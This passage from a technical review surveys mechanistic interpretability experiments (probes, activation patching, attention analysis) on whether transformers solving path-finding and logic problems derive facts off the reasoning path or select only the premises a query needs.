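To check that register tokens hold such pieces, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the pieces from these tokens after layer 4, and it reached an F1 score of 0.93. They also replaced the register tokens' states with those from another tree. This had no effect on the model's choice when the goal was up to four arrows away and hardly any at five, but a clear effect beyond that.

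Nearly all the register tokens that the paper identifies, including those at positions 36, 39 and 44, come before the goal, which is at position 45. Because of the causal mask, their subgoals cannot depend on the goal. They hardly depend on the tree either. Across 1,000 trees, each register token usually started from the same node number, such as 6 for the token at position 36. It started from another only if its usual node was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the text.

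Some of these climbs must therefore be on the wrong branch. In the example, 5 of the 14 nodes that are not leaves are off the path to 11. A register token that started from 3 would climb to 4, 14 and 8, and so store that 8 leads to 3. If the goal were 2 instead of 11, the stretch from 8 to 3 would be on the path, but the token's state would be the same.

The model is goal-directed at the last token but leaves off-path traces at other tokens. Finding such a trace with a probe would not show that the model derives everything, because each register token follows only one chain from one subgoal, which is much less than merging paths from every node. The traces also represent relations between nodes, not established facts.

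Brinkmann and colleagues do not report how often the model needs this extra work. In random binary trees with 16 nodes, roughly half of the leaves are more than five arrows below the root, so the extra work could matter in about half of the problems. It can help only with the first steps of the path, because after those the goal is close enough for the ordinary climb. It also matters only where the model has to choose between two arrows, which in the example happens only at the root. For nearby goals, the model does not need the register tokens' work, even when their subgoals happen to lie on the path.

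The last token can also hold off-path information. In the final two layers, the model identifies the children of the current node (the nodes one arrow below it) and favours those that are not leaves, as a fallback for goals that are too far away. After the last layer, a probe could read the current node's children with an F1 score of 0.98. In the example tree, the root's children are 1 and 7. If we read the tree as a logic problem with 9 as a given fact, 7 is an off-path fact one step away, and the model encodes it at the last token after reading the goal.

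### One chain among several

In a tree, the wrong branches share a root with the right one. Other studies use separate chains, so the model can ignore all but one. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts that each mix five chains of two links, such as A → B and B → C. Each prompt ends with the first node of one chain, and the model has to give the last node, so it has to follow the arrows forwards. It can still be goal-directed by following only the queried chain.

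A three-layer transformer could do this in two ways. In both, the first layer stores each link's first node at the token for its second node. The methods then differ:

| | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up one link at a time | the query's token finds A → B and copies B | the query's token finds B → C and copies C |
| Joining every chain first | the token for the last node of every chain collects that chain's first node | the query's token finds the last node whose chain starts with A |

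The second method applies rule synthesis to all five chains, though the answer needs only one. Sanford and colleagues had shown in theory that this saves layers on longer chains, but with two links both methods take three layers.

The trained model learned to look up one link at a time. In layer 2, the query's token attended only to the middle node of its own chain, and in layer 3 only to that chain's last node. Attention patterns are usually weak evidence of what a model computes, but they are more convincing here because the model has few other ways to reach the answer. It has a single head per layer, and its accuracy barely changed when Guo and colleagues skipped the small networks that process each token separately.

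It is less clear why training led to this method. Guo and colleagues simulated its development with only three adjustable numbers and reproduced the sudden rise in accuracy seen in the real model. But their simulation left out the other method, so it cannot explain why the model learned this one instead.

Before that rise, the model had guessed among the last nodes of the five chains. The older language model Llama2-7B did much the same with chains in ordinary English, such as "[A] is the father of [B]". Adding one distracting chain halved the probability it gave to the correct answer. After training on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, Llama2-7B gave the correct answer a high probability even among five chains. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to look up links one at a time. But a model that joined every chain first could also handle extra chains, so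 the result does not show which method Llama2-7B used.

The variable-binding model of Wu and colleagues solved a similar task differently. It has to work out some values the query does not need before it reaches the query. Some of the distractor chains in its programs are separate from the chain the query needs, and others branch off from it. Values moved from line to line of the program in layers 6 to 9, and the query's token retrieved the result in about layer 10.

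The structure of the programs may explain the difference, though neither study tested this. In a program, several later variables can refer to the same earlier one, so a value computed once can be reused. In the task with five chains, no two chains share a node, and a model that joined all five would use only one.

### Finding the queried rule

Pretrained language models also seem to select the statements that a question needs. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to detect this. It tested whether a classifier could tell which statements were useful from LLaMA-7B's attention alone, on ProofWriter problems that needed at most one reasoning step. The classifier compared each statement's attention pattern with the most similar patterns from other problems. It scored 0 if it did no better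 than with a randomly initialised model, and 100 if it was perfect.

The score was 45 with four statements in the problem and fell steadily as useless statements were added, reaching 9 with 24 statements. LLaMA still answered 86% of the 24-statement problems correctly, so it must have been selecting what it needed in some way that this summary of its attention mostly did not capture. The signal the classifier did detect was already present by layer 2, early enough that the model may simply have matched words in the question with words in the statements.

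Hou and colleagues also altered one useless statement in each problem, a change that should not affect the answer. Accuracy did not fall where the classifier could recover the order of the reasoning steps well, but it fell by about 10 percentage points where the classifier could not, so useless statements did influence some answers. Their only test of whether the model uses the attention they measured was on a different task, in which GPT-2 had to find the k-th smallest number in a list.

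Hong and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, intervened directly in larger models on a small logic problem:

- Rules: "A or B implies C" and "D implies E".
- Facts: A is true, D is true and B is false.
- Question: is C true?

The second rule and its fact are irrelevant, and "E is true" is an off-path fact. After a few solved examples, the model must write a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, "A is true". Hong and colleagues studied how the model computes the first word of that proof. To find the attention heads responsible, they changed the question from C to E and patched individual heads from one run into the other.

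In Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, they found four groups of heads that work in sequence:

1. At the query's token, the first group finds the rule that concludes C. One of these heads puts more than 85% of its attention on that rule's conclusion.
2. The second group carries this information to the last token of the prompt.
3. The third group looks through the facts from there and attends mostly to the relevant one.
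4. The fourth group settles on the variable to write, A.

Backward chaining follows this order, from the query to the rule and then to the facts. Hong and colleagues found similar groups in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B.

They then tested whether these 13 heads were enough to select the right fact. They ran Gemma-2-9B on one question, but fixed the outputs of every head outside this group at their values for the other question. The model's preference for the correct first word kept 94% of its usual strength. When they fixed all the heads, including these 13, the preference reversed completely. Taking the rule-finding heads out of the group also reversed it almost completely.

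Hong and colleagues conclude that the models are "lazy", meaning that they do little with the rules and facts before the question. But their main test could not have detected deduction done before the question. The two prompts differ only in the question, which comes last, so all earlier hidden states are the same in both. Even if Gemma had already derived that E is true, holding those states fixed or patching them would have changed nothing.

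The first word of the proof is also a poor place to look for derived facts, because it names a fact that the problem states. The model has to select the right premise, but it does not yet need the truth value of C, let alone E. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the model selects facts in a goal-directed way, but they provide little evidence about whether it derives the irrelevant conclusion, E. A probe could test whether it does at the words "D is true", which come after the rules and so are the first tokens where the model could combine that fact with "D implies E".

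### Work on the chain that the question leaves out

Hong and colleagues looked for the irrelevant chain more directly in a three-layer transformer they trained on longer versions of these problems. One problem has the rules "K implies D", "V implies E", "D or E implies A", "P implies T" and "T implies S". The facts give truth values for K, V and P. A question about A concerns the branched chain from K and V, and a question about S concerns the straight chain from P. The model again has to begin its proof with the right fact, and it solved every test problem.

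When the question was about the straight chain, a linear probe applied after layer 2 at the query's token could identify the start of that chain with more than 97% accuracy. When the question was about the branched chain, no probe at any layer, at the query's token or later, could identify the start of the straight chain with more than 32.7% accuracy, which is about as good as guessing among the three facts stated in each problem. This looks like what we would expect from a goal-directed model.

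Hong and colleagues did not probe the tokens before the query because the model cannot determine the answer until it has read the question. The model does need the question to identify the relevant chain, but the rules alone determine where each chain starts, so it could have computed the starting points earlier. The probes also looked for the fact at the start of the chain, not for a conclusion such as "S is true".

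For questions about the straight chain, layer 2 adds a characteristic signal at the query's token, which causes layer 3 to copy the answer from there. Hong and colleagues also intervened in the opposite direction. They estimated this signal by averaging over 1,000 problems and subtracted it in 500 new problems about the straight chain. Surprisingly, the model then consistently gave the correct first fact for the branched chain instead.

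The subtracted signal was the same in every problem, so it could not have contained anything about the particular rules and facts. The first two layers must therefore have prepared everything layer 3 needed to select the first fact of the unneeded chain. Yet a probe at the query's token, trained to read that fact in problems about the straight chain, was only about 27% accurate. The model had not stored the fact there in readable form, but it needed only one more layer to produce it.

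The reverse intervention failed. Adding the signal to problems about the branched chain made layer 3 put more than 95% of its attention on the query's token, but in more than 90% of cases the model did not name the start of the straight chain. In these problems, that token apparently did not contain the information to copy.

Training may explain why the two chains differ. Four out of five training questions were about the branched chain, so preparing it in every problem would usually be useful, while preparing the straight chain usually would not. Researchers could test this by reversing the proportions. If the model then prepared the straight chain regardless of the question, that would show that which unneeded facts it derives depends on how often training asked about each chain, as well as on the current question.
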